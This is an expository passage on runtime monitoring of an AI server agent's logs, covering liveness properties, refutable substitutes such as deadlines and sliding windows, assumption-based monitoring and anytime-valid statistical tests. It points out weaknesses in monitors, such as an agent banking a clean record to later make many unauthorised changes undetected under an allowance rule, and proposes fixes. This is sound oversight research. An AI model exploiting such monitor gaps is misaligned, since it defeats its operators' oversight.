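Before building a monitor, it helps to know whether a given model allows a log to refute wrong bounds on the average. Boker and colleagues prove that a program can always decide this. The table shows how hard this decision is for nondeterministic automata. PSPACE is the class of problems a program can solve using memory that grows polynomially with input size, and EXPSPACE allows exponential growth. A problem is PSPACE-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, and PSPACE-complete if it is also in PSPACE.

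| Task | Long-run average | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the automaton is safe | in EXPSPACE, PSPACE-hard | trivial, always safe |
| Decide whether it is live | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Construct its safety closure | polynomial time | trivial, the automaton itself |
| Decide whether two automata always give equal values | undecidable | open, according to Chalupa and colleagues |

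An automaton is safe if it always gives the same value as its closure. No algorithm can check this equality for two arbitrary long-run-average automata, but Boker and colleagues can check it here because the closure's weights become constant on every run. They first construct the closure and make it deterministic, which can increase its size exponentially. They then subtract its weights from those of the original automaton and check whether the resulting automaton gives 0 on every trace. This last check is in PSPACE, so the exponential growth accounts for the gap between the two bounds in the table, which Boker and colleagues left open.

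Liveness is easier to decide because the closure only has to equal the highest possible value on every trace. The power device fails this condition because its closure is 6 on one trace and 4 on another. All the tasks in the table take polynomial time if the automaton is deterministic, as it is when the log determines the system's state at each step.

QuAK, the Quantitative Automata Kit, is a C++ program that carries out these checks. It supports six value functions: the infimum, supremum, lim inf and lim sup of the weights, and the lim inf and lim sup of their running average. It does not support discounted totals, which Chalupa and colleagues list as future work. For the supported functions, it tests whether an automaton is safe or live, constructs its safety closure, and splits it into safe and live parts.

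The 2025 version of QuAK also returns a *witness*, a trace made of a finite beginning and a cycle that repeats forever. When Chalupa and colleagues tested whether the power device is safe, QuAK reported that it is not and returned the trace with "lo" at every step. On that trace the closure is 4 and the true average is 2, so an engineer can see which wrong hypotheses no log will refute.

QuAK can also run as a monitor. In one mode it tracks the highest and lowest values still possible, as the ghost monitor does, but for a specific model. In another it reports the running average, which is exact for the log so far but does not by itself bound the long-run average.

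## Horizons, deadlines and windows as refutable substitutes

Every deployment ends. When the company replaces its server agent, the log will have a last line and a final average. A reader may object that infinite traces are therefore irrelevant, and that a limit on the long-run average is really a limit on the average over the agent's working life.

The objection works if everyone knows the last step T in advance. A requirement is then a set of logs with T lines, and every requirement is settled by line T. But a refutation can come late. Let T be 1,000,000 and r be 0.01, so the agent complies if its total cost is at most 10,000. An agent that incurs one unit of cost every 50 steps runs at twice the permitted rate from the start, but the log refutes the limit only at step 500,050, with the 10,001st unit. Until then, the agent could still finish within the limit by incurring no more cost.

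Confirming compliance takes even longer, until at least step 990,000, because an agent with a clean record could still incur a cost on every remaining step. Refuting the recovery requirement can take longer still. If a fault appears at line 200 and never clears, the requirement is refuted only at line 1,000,000.

### Runs with an unknown end

Companies rarely know T. Suppose this one knows only that the agent will stop within a century. At one step per second, that is about 3.2 billion steps. An agent that runs at twice the permitted rate could still return to compliance at any time in the first fifty years, so the log could not refute the limit before then.

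If the run's length has no upper bound, knowing that the run will end does not help the auditor. When r is above zero, enough cost-free steps bring any average down to r, so any log can be extended to a finite run that complies. The auditor can reach a verdict only once the log records the shutdown, which is too late to correct the agent.

The framework of Aceto and colleagues counts runs that stop as well as infinite ones, so a definite verdict on a log must hold both if the run ends there and if it continues in any way. This added condition can remove definite verdicts but never create new ones. One of their examples requires that a certain event occur only finitely often. No log can refute or confirm this requirement, and the same is true when only infinite runs count. If the auditor rules out infinite runs, every run meets the requirement, so it excludes nothing.

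A useful horizon therefore has to be much shorter than the agent's life. The company has to choose it, and doing so replaces the original requirement with a different one.

### What a refutable substitute gives up

Suppose the company replaces a liveness property P, such as the recovery requirement or the long-run average limit, with a safety property Q. Unless Q accepts every trace, it rejects some trace that meets P.

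A liveness property P has no bad prefixes, so its safety closure cl(P) is the set of all traces. Amjad and colleagues give this as an equivalent definition of liveness. Any safety property Q that accepts every trace in P also contains cl(P), so Q accepts every trace.

A direct argument gives a slightly stronger result. Let w be any log that refutes Q. Since P is a liveness property, w can be extended to a trace that meets P but violates Q. So whenever an alarm for Q goes off, the agent may still go on to meet P. The argument requires only one bad prefix, so it also covers substitutes that are not safety properties.

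A substitute that a log can refute is therefore never weaker than the liveness property it replaces. If it is stronger, an agent that never triggers the alarm also meets the original requirement. If it is neither stronger nor weaker, it rejects some agents that meet the original requirement and accepts some that don't. For example, "the agent restores service at least once in the first 1,000 lines" rejects an agent that never has a fault, and accepts one that repairs its first fault in those lines and ignores all later ones.

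Any stronger substitute can be replaced by a more lenient one. If Q is a safety property strictly stronger than P, some trace t meets P but violates Q, and the company could add t to the traces that Q accepts. The enlarged requirement still implies P. It is also still a safety property, because any other trace that Q rejects has a prefix long enough both to be bad for Q and to differ from t. The company therefore cannot choose a deadline or allowance by logic alone.

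### Deadlines for restoration

For recovery, the natural substitute is a deadline of k steps. If line i shows a fault, one of lines i + 1 to i + k must show a restoration. In temporal logic this is □(f → ◊≤k s). *From Liveness to Promptness* (Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi, 2007) explains that the bounded operator adds no expressive power, because it abbreviates "s holds now, or at the next step, or at the step after that…", nested k deep.

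A fault followed by k lines without a restoration is a bad prefix, so the deadline is a safety property. It also implies the recovery requirement. With k = 60, if a permanent fault occurs at line 200, the record refutes the deadline once it reaches line 260. The same deadline can be refuted for the agent whose outages keep doubling in length. Its seventh outage lasts 64 lines, from line 70 to line 133, so the record refutes the deadline at line 130.

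Deadlines in seconds also require the assumption that time advances without bound. In a log with timestamps of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, time never reaches one second. If the first line shows a fault and no restoration ever follows, the trace violates a 60-second deadline, but no prefix is bad because the deadline never passes. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) handles such cases by defining safety and liveness relative to a condition such as the progress of time. A more ordinary version arises when an agent crashes and stops its logger too. No new lines appear, so a deadline counted in lines never expires, and the auditor needs a clock that runs independently of the agent.

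Kupferman and colleagues observe that designers tend to read "eventually" as "within k steps" for some unknown k. *formal methods for doing what* (2007), a blog post, treats this implicit bound as one of the main issues in analysing a scheduler, and notes that a bound can turn a liveness property into a safety property. It still defends "every process eventually makes progress" as a sensible abstraction.

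There are practical reasons to leave out the number k. Kupferman and colleagues mention that the right k may depend on a system that nobody has built yet, and may change when the system changes. A large k can also make an automaton for the requirement very large. *Taming Large Bounds in Synthesis from Bounded-Liveness Specifications* (Heim and Dimitrova, 2023) addresses this last problem with a new method for automatically constructing systems from requirements with bounded operators.

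*Finitary winning in omega-regular games* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn, 2009) describes another advantage of unbounded liveness, which is that it does not depend on how finely a model divides behaviour into steps. If the agent starts to log every ten seconds instead of every second, a deadline of 60 lines grows from one minute to ten, but the requirement to recover eventually stays the same.

### Limits on the rate of cost

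For the long-run average limit, the company has several substitutes to choose from. Each step again costs between 0 and 1.

- A *budget per period* divides the trace into consecutive periods of W steps and permits a cost of at most rW in each.
- A *sliding window* permits at most rW in any W consecutive steps, so S_(n+W) − S_n ≤ rW for every n ≥ 0.
- A *running average with a start-up time* N requires S_n ≤ rn for every n ≥ N.
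- An *allowance* B requires S_n ≤ rn + B for every n.

All four are safety properties, because any violation happens at an identifiable step and later steps cannot undo it. All four also imply the long-run average limit. The running-average limit implies it directly. An allowance gives S_n/n ≤ r + B/n, which approaches r as n grows. Under a budget per period, the first n steps fall in at most n/W + 1 periods, so S_n ≤ rn + rW, which is an allowance with B = rW. The sliding window implies the budget per period, since each period is a window of W steps.

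The budget per period is weaker than the sliding window because an agent can cluster unauthorised changes around the boundary between two periods. With r = 0.01 and W = 10,000, each period has a budget of 100. An agent could make 100 unauthorised changes in the last 100 steps of one period and another 100 in the first 100 steps of the next. These 200 consecutive changes would stay within both budgets, but the sliding window would allow only 100 of them.

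### How quickly each limit detects a breach

The agent that incurs one cost every 50 steps breaches the limit on a window of 10,000 steps at step 5,050, when it incurs its 101st cost. With an allowance of B = 100, the same agent does not breach the limit until step 10,050. After k costs it is at step 50k, where the allowance permits a total of 0.5k + 100, and k first exceeds this total at k = 201.

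The table compares the limits for this agent and two others, all with r = 0.01. The second agent incurs a cost every 99 steps, which exceeds the permitted rate by only about one per cent. The third incurs no cost for a million steps and then one every 50 steps. Its detection times count from the end of the cost-free period.

| Requirement | One cost every 50 steps | One cost every 99 steps | Every 50 steps after a million clean steps |
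|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run average limit | never | never | never |
| Average over a run of 1,000,000 steps | 500,050 | 990,099 | run already over |
| Budget of 100 per 10,000-step period | 5,050 | 9,999 | 5,050 |
| Sliding window of 10,000 steps, at most 100 | 5,050 | 9,999 | 5,050 |
| Running average from step 10,000 | 5,050 | 9,999 | 1,000,050 |
| Allowance with B = 100 | 10,050 | 990,099 | 1,010,050 |

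A record can refute a limit on the running average before the start-up time ends. At step 5,050 the total is 101, and it cannot fall to the 100 that the rule permits at step 10,000. A monitor that waits for the start-up time to end would report the breach only at step 10,000.

A small excess can go undetected for a long time because the allowance limits only the accumulated difference between the total and rn. With one cost every 99 steps, that difference grows by 0.01 per cost, so the agent needs more than 10,000 costs to exceed an allowance of 100.

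The last column shows a more serious weakness. Under both the allowance and the running average, the longer the clean record, the more unauthorised changes the agent can make later without breaking the limit. After a million clean steps, an allowance of 100 would let the agent make 10,202 unauthorised changes in a row. The window avoids this problem because it excludes steps more than 10,000 lines back.

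The company can keep the allowance but remove the credit by applying the rule from every starting point, so that S_n − S_m ≤ r(n − m) + B whenever m < n. A monitor can check this with one counter that rises by each cost, falls by r at each step, and never drops below zero. An alarm goes off when the counter exceeds B. For the agent with the clean record, the alarm now goes off 10,000 steps after its behaviour changes, instead of 1,010,050.

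### Compliant agents that set off the alarm

An agent might incur 150 costs in its first 1,000 steps, perhaps because of a faulty configuration, and none afterwards. Its long-run average is zero, the lowest possible, so it meets the original limit. But it breaches the 10,000-step window at its 101st cost, and it also breaches the allowance, which permits at most 110 costs by step 1,000.

This agent would pass if the allowance were raised to 150, but the rule would then not detect the agent that runs at twice the permitted rate until step 15,050. An agent with 200 early costs would still breach the rule. The trade-off proof shows that with any finite allowance, the rule rejects some agent that meets the long-run limit.

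Such an alarm is false only if it is read as a claim about the long-run average. If 150 unauthorised changes in 1,000 steps would damage the company, the window describes what the company wants better than the average does, and the alarm is correct. The case for keeping the average is stronger when early errors do little harm and the company cares mainly about how the agent behaves once it has settled.

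### A deadline that merely exists

To avoid choosing a number, a company might require only that *some* deadline exist. Alur and Henzinger (1998) studied this idea in *Finitary Fairness* for schedulers, which decide which process a computer runs next. Suppose two processes, x and y, share a processor. A schedule is *fair* if both processes get infinitely many turns. It is *k-bounded* if neither process gets more than k turns in a row, and *bounded* if it is k-bounded for some k. The schedule x y xx y xxx y xxxx y …, in which the runs of x keep growing, is fair but not bounded.

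For a fixed k, being k-bounded is a safety property, since k + 1 turns in a row for the same process refute it. Being bounded, which means being k-bounded for some k, is a liveness property. A log with a million turns in a row for x rules out only the values of k below a million. Similarly, after the server agent has an outage of 1,000 lines, there may still be a k that covers every outage. No log can therefore refute "some deadline exists", even though it is stronger than the recovery requirement.

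Alur and Henzinger justify bounded schedules by the limits of real machines. If a non-random scheduler with finite memory always produces fair schedules, there must be a bound on how long it can ignore a process. Otherwise it could return to an earlier internal state while still ignoring that process, and then repeat the same loop forever.

Their argument also shows that a company can hardly avoid deadlines by writing a cleverer rule. Let Q be a safety property that implies the recovery requirement and can be recognised by a machine with k states. If Q accepted a trace with a fault followed by k lines without a restoration, the machine would visit some state twice during those lines. It would then also accept the trace that repeats the lines between the two visits forever. That trace contains a fault with no later restoration, so Q would not imply recovery. Any such Q therefore imposes a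 deadline of at most k steps, even if it doesn't state one.

This result need not hold for a rule that requires unlimited memory, because the deadline can grow. For instance, the company could require that a fault at line i be followed by a restoration by line 2i. This rule is a safety property and implies recovery, but the agent with doubling outages complies with it. Alur and Henzinger generalise their definition to cover such rules if a program can check them.

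Chance is another exception. A scheduler that tosses a fair coin at every step is fair with probability 1 but bounded with probability 0, because runs of every length eventually occur. Random errors cause the same problem for sliding windows. Suppose an agent makes an unauthorised change at each step with probability 0.005, independently of other steps. With probability 1, its long-run average is half the permitted 0.01, and it still eventually breaches the window by making 101 changes within 10,000 steps, although this may take an extremely long time.

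Assuming that a bound exists can still be useful in proofs, even if its value is unknown. In distributed computing, *consensus* means that all the working processes agree on a common value. Under ordinary fairness, no algorithm can guarantee consensus if even one process may fail. Alur and Henzinger show that an algorithm can guarantee it if the schedule is bounded, even if the algorithm is not given the bound. No log could refute the assumption that such a bound exists.

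Each run of a system can also have a bound even when no single bound covers every run. Kupferman and colleagues describe a system that starts in a state where q holds and may stay there for any number of steps. It may then pass through one state where q fails, after which q holds forever. On every run, q eventually holds for good. But for any k, some run waits k steps before q fails, so no deadline covers all runs. Similarly, each copy of the server agent might settle down after some finite time without any common deadline fitting all the copies. Their logic, PROMPT-LTL, can express the requirement of a common bound. This requirement applies to all of a system's runs together, so it does not correspond to any set of acceptable traces. Given a finite-state model of the system, a program can check it at the same level of complexity as ordinary temporal logic.

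### Windows of varying length

Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2013), in *Looking at Mean-Payoff and Total-Payoff through Windows*, make the same distinction for long-run averages, between a bound fixed in advance and a bound that only has to exist. They treat higher values as better, but their definitions also work for costs. A window opens at each step j and *closes* as soon as the average cost since j is at most r. Their strictest objective requires every window to close within W steps.

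This is more lenient than the sliding window, which checks every stretch of exactly W steps. Let r be 0.01 and W be 10,000, and suppose an agent makes 10 changes in steps 1 to 10, another 100 in steps 1,001 to 1,100, and none afterwards. The window that opens at step 1 closes at step 1,000, and the one that opens at step 1,001 closes at step 11,000, after exactly 10,000 steps. Every other window also closes within 10,000 steps. But the first 10,000 steps contain 110 changes, which exceeds the sliding window's limit of 100.

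Chatterjee and colleagues define four versions of their objective, depending on whether W is fixed and whether the rule applies from the first step.

| Version | Maximum window length | Applies from | Can a log refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fixed | fixed in advance | the first step | yes, every violation |
| Fixed | fixed in advance | some later, unspecified step | never |
| Direct bounded | some maximum exists | the first step | never |
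| Bounded | some maximum exists | some later, unspecified step | never |

No finite log can refute the last three versions, because any log could continue with no further cost, and all its open windows would then eventually close. A company that wants a refutable rule therefore has to fix both the maximum length and the starting point.

Even the bounded version, which is the weakest, implies the long-run average limit, because from some step on the trace splits into segments of bounded length that each average at most r. The converse fails, as Chatterjee and colleagues show with a game in which an opponent delays the closing of windows for longer and longer. A similar trace for r = 0.5 repeats a pattern of one step that costs 1, a run of steps that cost 0.5 each, and one step that costs 0, with a longer run each time. Its average converges to 0.5, and it even stays within an allowance of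 B = 0.5. But each window that opens at a step of cost 1 closes only at the next step of cost 0, so the windows grow without bound.

Fixing the window's length also makes a controller easier to design. When only one quantity is averaged, a program can decide in polynomial time whether a controller can meet a fixed window of moderate length whatever its environment does. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the long-run average. With several quantities, the fixed-window problem takes exponential time. If the window needs some maximum length but none is set in advance, no primitive recursive algorithm can solve the problem with several quantities, and that class includes nearly every algorithm in practical use.

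The company can also use a finite-state model with some slack to choose a window length. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that if a controller can keep the average strictly better than the limit, it can also close every window within (|S| − 1)(|S|·M + 1) steps. Here |S| is the number of states, and M is the largest absolute weight after rescaling so that the limit becomes zero and all weights are whole numbers. For r = 0.01 and costs of 0 or 1, a cost-free step has a weight of 1 and a costly step has a weight of −99, so M is 99. With ten states, the bound is 9 × 991, or 8,919 steps. If the model is accurate, a suitable controller can comply with a window of this length.

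## Verdicts that rest on assumptions about the system

Deadlines and windows make a requirement refutable by changing it. The company can also keep the original requirement and treat some continuations of the log as impossible. A log that records the loss of the only copy of a database then refutes the recovery requirement, because no restoration can follow such a loss.

*Monitorability Under Assumptions* (Henzinger and Saraç, 2020) develops the general theory. An *assumption* A is a set of traces that the auditor takes to include the observed one, so a verdict under A need only hold for the log's continuations in A. The requirement is monitorable under A if every log that A allows can still lead to a verdict. An assumption may come from a model of the system, a fact about its surroundings (such as that clocks keep ticking), or another monitor.

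Their opening example is the rule that an acknowledgement must follow every request, which has the same form as the recovery requirement. Suppose that a second fault during an outage always disables the agent's repair tool, so that no restoration ever follows. Two faults in a row then refute the recovery requirement. Any log could continue with two faults in a row, so the requirement has no ugly prefix under this assumption. Every prefix is ugly without the assumption.

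A monitor that relies on this assumption still misses the simplest violation, in which a single fault appears and nothing else ever happens. A restoration remains possible at every step, so no log refutes the requirement. A monitor can catch every violation only if the requirement is a safety property *relative to A*, meaning that every violating trace in A has a prefix that refutes the requirement under A.

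The company gets this with a different assumption, that service never comes back if it is not back within 60 steps of a fault. An outage of 60 steps then refutes the recovery requirement. A 60-step deadline would set off an alarm at the same line, but here the alarm means that the original requirement has been breached, provided the assumption is true.

### What a useful assumption excludes

Suppose A contains every trace that meets the recovery requirement and a trace t that violates it. Because recovery is a liveness property, every prefix of t has a continuation that meets the requirement. That continuation is in A, so no prefix of t refutes the requirement under A. To refute the requirement from a prefix, the auditor has to assume that some continuations that meet it cannot happen, as the 60-step assumption does by excluding late restorations.

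Henzinger and Saraç show how to construct an assumption that turns any property P into a relative safety property. The assumption excludes exactly the traces that violate P but have no bad prefix. If P is the long-run average limit, this excludes every violating trace, so the assumption is P itself and the auditor has nothing left to check. Gorostiaga and Sánchez, in *General Monitorability of Totally Ordered Verdict Domains*, likewise note that assuming a property makes it a tautology.

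An assumption can exclude a numerical value without making the log more informative. Suppose each line records the server's load on a scale from 0 to 1, and the auditor wants to know the highest load that the trace reaches or approaches. If the auditor assumes that the load stays below 1 by some fixed but unknown margin, that assumption rules out 1 before the log begins. But after any log, every value between the highest load so far and 1 remains possible, because the next line could record it.

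A stronger assumption can even make a verdict impossible. The cap combined with infinitely many restorations has no ugly prefix, because the agent could always exceed the cap. But if the company installs a gate that blocks every change beyond the cap, and the auditor assumes that the gate works, no possible trace exceeds the cap. Only the demand for restorations is left, and no log can settle it. The gate improves the system but makes the requirement unmonitorable, because it removes the only logs that could have led to a verdict. Henzinger and Saraç give an example of the same form. Relative safety cannot be lost this way, because a property that is safe under one assumption stays safe under every stronger one.

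Auditors may also disagree about which assumption is right. Suppose the log marks software updates, and the requirement is that the agent restore service infinitely often. One engineer believes that an updated agent will keep restoring service forever, and another believes that it will eventually stop for good. Once an update appears in the log, the requirement is confirmed under the first belief and refuted under the second. An auditor who knows only that one of the two engineers is right cannot reach a verdict from any later line. Henzinger and Saraç prove that a property stays monitorable under the weaker assumption that at least one of two assumptions holds, if the two never lead to opposite verdicts in this way.

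Assumptions can also reduce the number of counters a monitor needs. Suppose deployments must never outnumber tests, and tests must never outnumber reviews. A monitor needs one counter for the gap between deployments and tests and another for the gap between tests and reviews. If another monitor guarantees that tests never outnumber reviews, the first monitor needs only one counter. Henzinger and Saraç prove that in longer chains of comparisons, a monitor needs one fewer counter for each comparison that another monitor covers.

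An auditor can often test the assumption and the requirement together. *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2021) describes monitors built from a requirement and a full or partial model of the system. These monitors can also check whether the trace follows the model. If service returns 90 steps after a fault, the log refutes the 60-step assumption, and the auditor must withdraw the refutation announced at step 60.

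### One trace and the process behind it

Statistical assumptions link the past to the future without ruling out any continuation. Suppose the steps' costs are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, each with mean μ. A run of high costs could still follow a log of low ones, or the reverse, but by the law of large numbers, the running average converges to μ with probability 1.

The company can now make two claims. The first, "This trace has a long-run average of at most 0.10", is about one infinite sequence, and no log can refute it. The second, "The mean cost per step is at most 0.10", is about the process that generates the sequence. A log can be evidence against the second claim because the same mean applies to the lines already written and the lines to come.

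Without independence, a limit can hold for the expected number of unauthorised changes at each step but fail for the long-run average. Suppose the company tosses a coin at launch to pick one of two versions of the agent. One version never makes an unauthorised change, and the other makes one on 20 per cent of its steps, at random. Before the toss, the expected number of unauthorised changes at each step is 0.10. The long-run average is either 0 or 0.20, depending on the toss, so half of all launches exceed a limit of 0.10.

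An auditor can soon tell from a single log which version is running, but needs several launches to learn how often the company launches each one. *If At First You Don't Succeed* (2023) investigates how much more a monitor can check when it observes several runs. For example, a single run cannot refute the claim that a system is *able* to take a certain action, since the system may have been able to take it even if it didn't.

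### Popper on probability statements

Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation by observation, but he admitted in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959, a translation of his 1934 book) that no finite number of observations can contradict a probability statement. If a coin lands heads a thousand times in a row, the hypothesis that it is fair gives this result a tiny probability, but not zero. Under that hypothesis, we should even expect such a run in a long enough series of tosses.

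In a note added to the English edition, Popper traces a related difficulty to the same source as the theory of liveness does. Two heads in a row refute "After every toss of heads, the next toss is tails", but no finite record can refute "After every toss of heads, there is a later toss of tails", because it sets no limit on how late the tails may come. The second statement has the form of the recovery requirement, and the first is a bounded version with a deadline of one step.

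Physicists nevertheless routinely reject probability hypotheses. Popper explains this as "practical falsification", which depends on a methodological decision to treat extremely improbable events as ruled out. Without that decision, chance could explain anything. One could even claim that particles move at random and that the law of gravity is an accident of our cosmic period, since a random universe that lasted long enough would almost certainly contain such a period. Popper therefore proposes a rule that scientists should never explain reproducible regularities as accumulations of accidents.

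The same rule suits an auditor. A supplier could attribute any record of errors to bad luck, and no log would prove the supplier wrong. So the auditor must decide in advance how improbable a log has to be under the supplier's claim to justify rejecting that claim. Rejecting it then carries a known risk of error, whereas refuting a cumulative cap carries no such risk.

### Kelly's grades of inquiry

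The philosopher Kevin Kelly asked what a method of inquiry can achieve if certainty is out of reach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* traces this tradition to work by Hilary Putnam and Mark Gold in the 1960s. *Epistemology, Reliable Inquiry and Topology* (Schulte and Juhl, 1996) introduces Kelly's version, in which a hypothesis is a set of infinite data streams. A hypothesis is *refutable with certainty* if finite data refute it whenever it is false. These hypotheses are the closed sets, which are also called safety properties.

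An inquirer can succeed in a weaker sense by reaching the truth without knowing when. Schulte and Juhl consider the hypothesis that there are only finitely many kinds of elementary particle, with an annual report on whether physicists have found a new one. No finite series of reports verifies or refutes it. But suppose a method answers "yes" after a year without a discovery and "no" after a year with one. The hypothesis is *verifiable in the limit* because the method eventually answers "yes" every year if the hypothesis is true, and answers "no" infinitely many times if it is false.

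Kelly's *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996) describes the third grade, in which the method outputs a number after each observation and need not settle on an answer. A hypothesis is *verifiable gradually* if the numbers converge to 1 exactly when the hypothesis is true. These grades correspond to levels of the Borel hierarchy.

| Grade | What the method does | Level | Requirement on the agent |
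|---|---|---|---|
| Refutable with certainty | announces a refutation exactly on violating traces, and never retracts it | Π₁ | cumulative cap |
| Refutable in the limit | settles on "no" exactly on violating traces | Π₂ | every fault eventually followed by restoration |
| Verifiable in the limit | settles on "yes" exactly on compliant traces | Σ₂ | eventually fault-free for good |
| Verifiable gradually | outputs numbers that converge to 1 exactly on compliant traces | Π₃ | long-run average limit |

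The method for recovery is to answer "no" while a fault is outstanding and "yes" otherwise. RV-LTL gives these answers as its provisional verdicts, so it in effect refutes the recovery requirement in the limit.

For the average limit, the method can output 1 minus the amount by which the running average exceeds r. The limit requires this excess to converge to zero, which happens exactly when the output converges to 1. With r = 0.10 and a running average of 0.12, the output is 0.98. This number is not a probability of compliance, and it does not show where the average is heading. No method can do better, because the average limit is in neither class of the second level.

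Kelly's grades also depend on assumptions. The *Review of Kevin Kelly, The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* quotes his policy of asking "whether reliable induction is possible relative to them". For example, if we assume that service never returns after 60 steps, recovery changes from "refutable in the limit" to "refutable with certainty".

Success in the limit puts no bound on the risk of error at any given time. Genin and Kelly (2018), in *Inductive vs. Deductive Statistical Inference*, define a statistical counterpart of refutation that includes such a bound. A hypothesis is *statistically refutable* if, for every error rate α above zero, some test rejects it with probability below α when it is true and, when it is false, with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows. They show that, under a mild condition, these hypotheses are again the closed sets of a topology on the possible random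 processes.

For independent costs between 0 and 1, the claim "the mean is at most 0.10" is statistically refutable. It is not statistically verifiable, because a mean just above 0.10 produces almost the same logs as a mean of exactly 0.10. This claim about the process therefore has the same asymmetry as the cumulative cap, which a finite record can refute but not verify.

### Testing a claimed average

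Suppose the supplier claims that the agent's mean cost is at most 0.10, and the auditor decides in advance to examine 10,000 steps. The observed average is 0.12, for a total cost of 1,200, but the expected total under the claim is at most 1,000. If n independent costs between 0 and 1 have a mean of at most μ, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that their average reaches μ + t by exp(−2nt²). Here n is 10,000 and t is 0.02, so the bound is exp(−8), or about 0.0003.

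That figure is an upper bound on the probability of so high an average if the claim is true, not the probability that the claim is true. A sharper version of the inequality brings the bound below one in a billion. Even so, the log does not refute the long-run average limit for this trace, since another 2,000 cost-free steps would bring the average down to exactly 0.10.

Popper asked where "high improbability" begins, and answered that the exact boundary hardly matters for large samples. Hoeffding's inequality supports his answer. With 10,000 steps, an auditor who tolerates an error rate of one in a thousand rejects the claimed limit of 0.1 when the average reaches 0.119, and one who tolerates only one in a million rejects it at 0.126. With a million steps, both thresholds lie between 0.101 and 0.103.

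The verdict depends much more on the assumption of independence. Suppose costs come in blocks, so that each configuration error affects 100 consecutive steps. The 10,000 steps then contain only 100 independent blocks, and the bound becomes exp(−0.08), or 0.92, so an average of 0.12 would be unremarkable.

The auditor can drop the assumption that steps are independent by testing a stronger claim, that the expected cost at every step is at most 0.10 *given everything that has happened so far*. Hoeffding's bound still holds under this claim. An agent whose errors come in blocks can violate the claim even if its long-run average is below 0.10, because one error makes another likely at the next step. Rejecting the claim therefore does not show whether the long-run average is too high or the errors merely come in clusters.

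### Testing a claimed chance of recovery

Suppose the supplier claims that during any outage the agent has at least a 1 per cent chance of restoring service at each step, whatever has happened before. The chance of 500 steps without a restoration is then at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066. An auditor who had decided to reject claims at the 1 per cent level would reject this one after observing such an outage.

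The result counts against the 1 per cent figure, but not against the claim that the agent eventually restores service. If the chance per step were 0.1 per cent, 500 steps without a restoration would have a probability of about 0.61, and the agent would still restore service at some point with probability 1. Any finite outage would be unsurprising if the chance per step were positive but small enough, so the claim that the chance has some positive lower bound is as hard to refute as the claim that some deadline exists.

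The lower bound matters because a positive chance of recovery at every step does not guarantee that service returns. Suppose the chance is 1/4 at the first step of an outage, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third, and so on. The probability that service never returns is then the product of 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and all the later factors, which is 1/2.

The auditor must also choose the outage before knowing its length. If the claim is true and the chance is exactly 1 per cent, about 6 or 7 of every 1,000 outages will last at least 500 steps. An auditor who looks through 1,000 outages and tests only the longest will almost certainly reject a true claim.

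### Checking the log repeatedly

A company monitors its agent continuously and wants to stop it as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The bound of exp(−8) holds only for one test after a number of steps fixed in advance, so it does not apply here. If the auditor runs a new test after each step, each with a 5 per cent error rate, every test adds another chance of a false alarm. With independent random costs and a mean of exactly 0.10, the running average will eventually cross the threshold with probability 1.

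One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the tests. Suppose the auditor checks every 1,000 steps and gives check k an error rate of 0.05/(k(k + 1)). These rates add up to 0.05 over infinitely many checks. At the tenth check, at step 10,000, the threshold is 0.1196, so an average of 0.12 still leads to rejection. The threshold for a single planned test at that step, with an error rate of 0.05, would have been 0.1122. If the auditor instead checks after every step and divides the error in the same way, the threshold at step 10,000 rises to 0.133, and an average of 0.12 no longer leads to rejection.

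A more efficient remedy treats the test as a bet against the supplier's claim. The auditor starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and multiplies it after each step by exp(0.08(x − 0.10) − 0.0008), where x is the cost of that step. A cost of 1 raises the money by about 7.4 per cent, and a cost of 0 lowers it by about 0.9 per cent. If the expected cost of the next step is always at most 0.10, given everything so far, the money does not grow on average. A theorem Jean Ville proved in 1939 then implies that the probability of the money *ever* reaching K is at most 1/K.

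After 10,000 steps with a total cost of 1,200, the auditor has e⁸ units, or about 2,981. The bound is about 0.0003, as in the planned test, but it now holds whenever the auditor decides to stop. Statisticians call such tests *anytime-valid*. The number 0.08 suits this excess and this number of steps, and the auditor has to choose it before seeing the data.

An auditor who raises the alarm at 20 units has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever accusing an agent whose expected cost never exceeds 0.10. In terms of the running total, the alarm goes off when S_n reaches 0.11n + 37.4. A company could write this kind of allowance into a contract, with a rate of 0.11 and B of about 37, and use the statistical assumption to work out the risk of a false alarm from its choice of B.

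The test also shares the weaknesses of an allowance. An agent with a mean of 0.105 breaks the supplier's claim but stays below the rate of 0.11, so the alarm may never go off. With a smaller bet, using 0.02 in place of 0.08, the test would detect this agent after about 60,000 steps. The auditor can split the initial unit among bets of several sizes because, if the claim is true, their total does not grow on average either.

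Drift is a harder problem. After 10,000 steps without an unauthorised change, the first bet has shrunk to e^(−88) units, and the agent could then make more than 1,200 unauthorised changes in a row before the bet returned to 1 unit. The auditor can reset the bet to 1 whenever it falls lower, but then loses the 5 per cent guarantee. With resets, false alarms become certain over an endless run, and the auditor can control only how rare they are.

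If the log records the date of a model update, the auditor can start a new test there. Suppose an agent averages 0.05 for 8,000 steps and 0.30 for the 2,000 steps after an update. The average over all 10,000 steps is 0.10, which gives no reason to reject the claim. A test on only the steps after the update rejects it, with a Hoeffding bound of exp(−160).

### A monitor for long-run rates

Some monitors estimate a long-run rate instead of testing one claimed value. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) presents such monitors for systems that make decisions about people. A fairness requirement might limit the difference between the rates at which a bank lends to two groups. The monitor reads one long run and, after each observation, outputs an interval that contains the true value with a chosen level of confidence.

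The monitor works without details of the system's inner workings, but its verdicts depend on assumptions about their general form. The system must be a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one, and the monitor observes only part of each state. The chain must not be periodic, and it must start in its long-run distribution. The monitor must also be given an upper bound on the chain's *mixing time*, roughly the number of steps after which its state depends little on where it started. Under these assumptions, a single run gives information about the whole distribution of runs.

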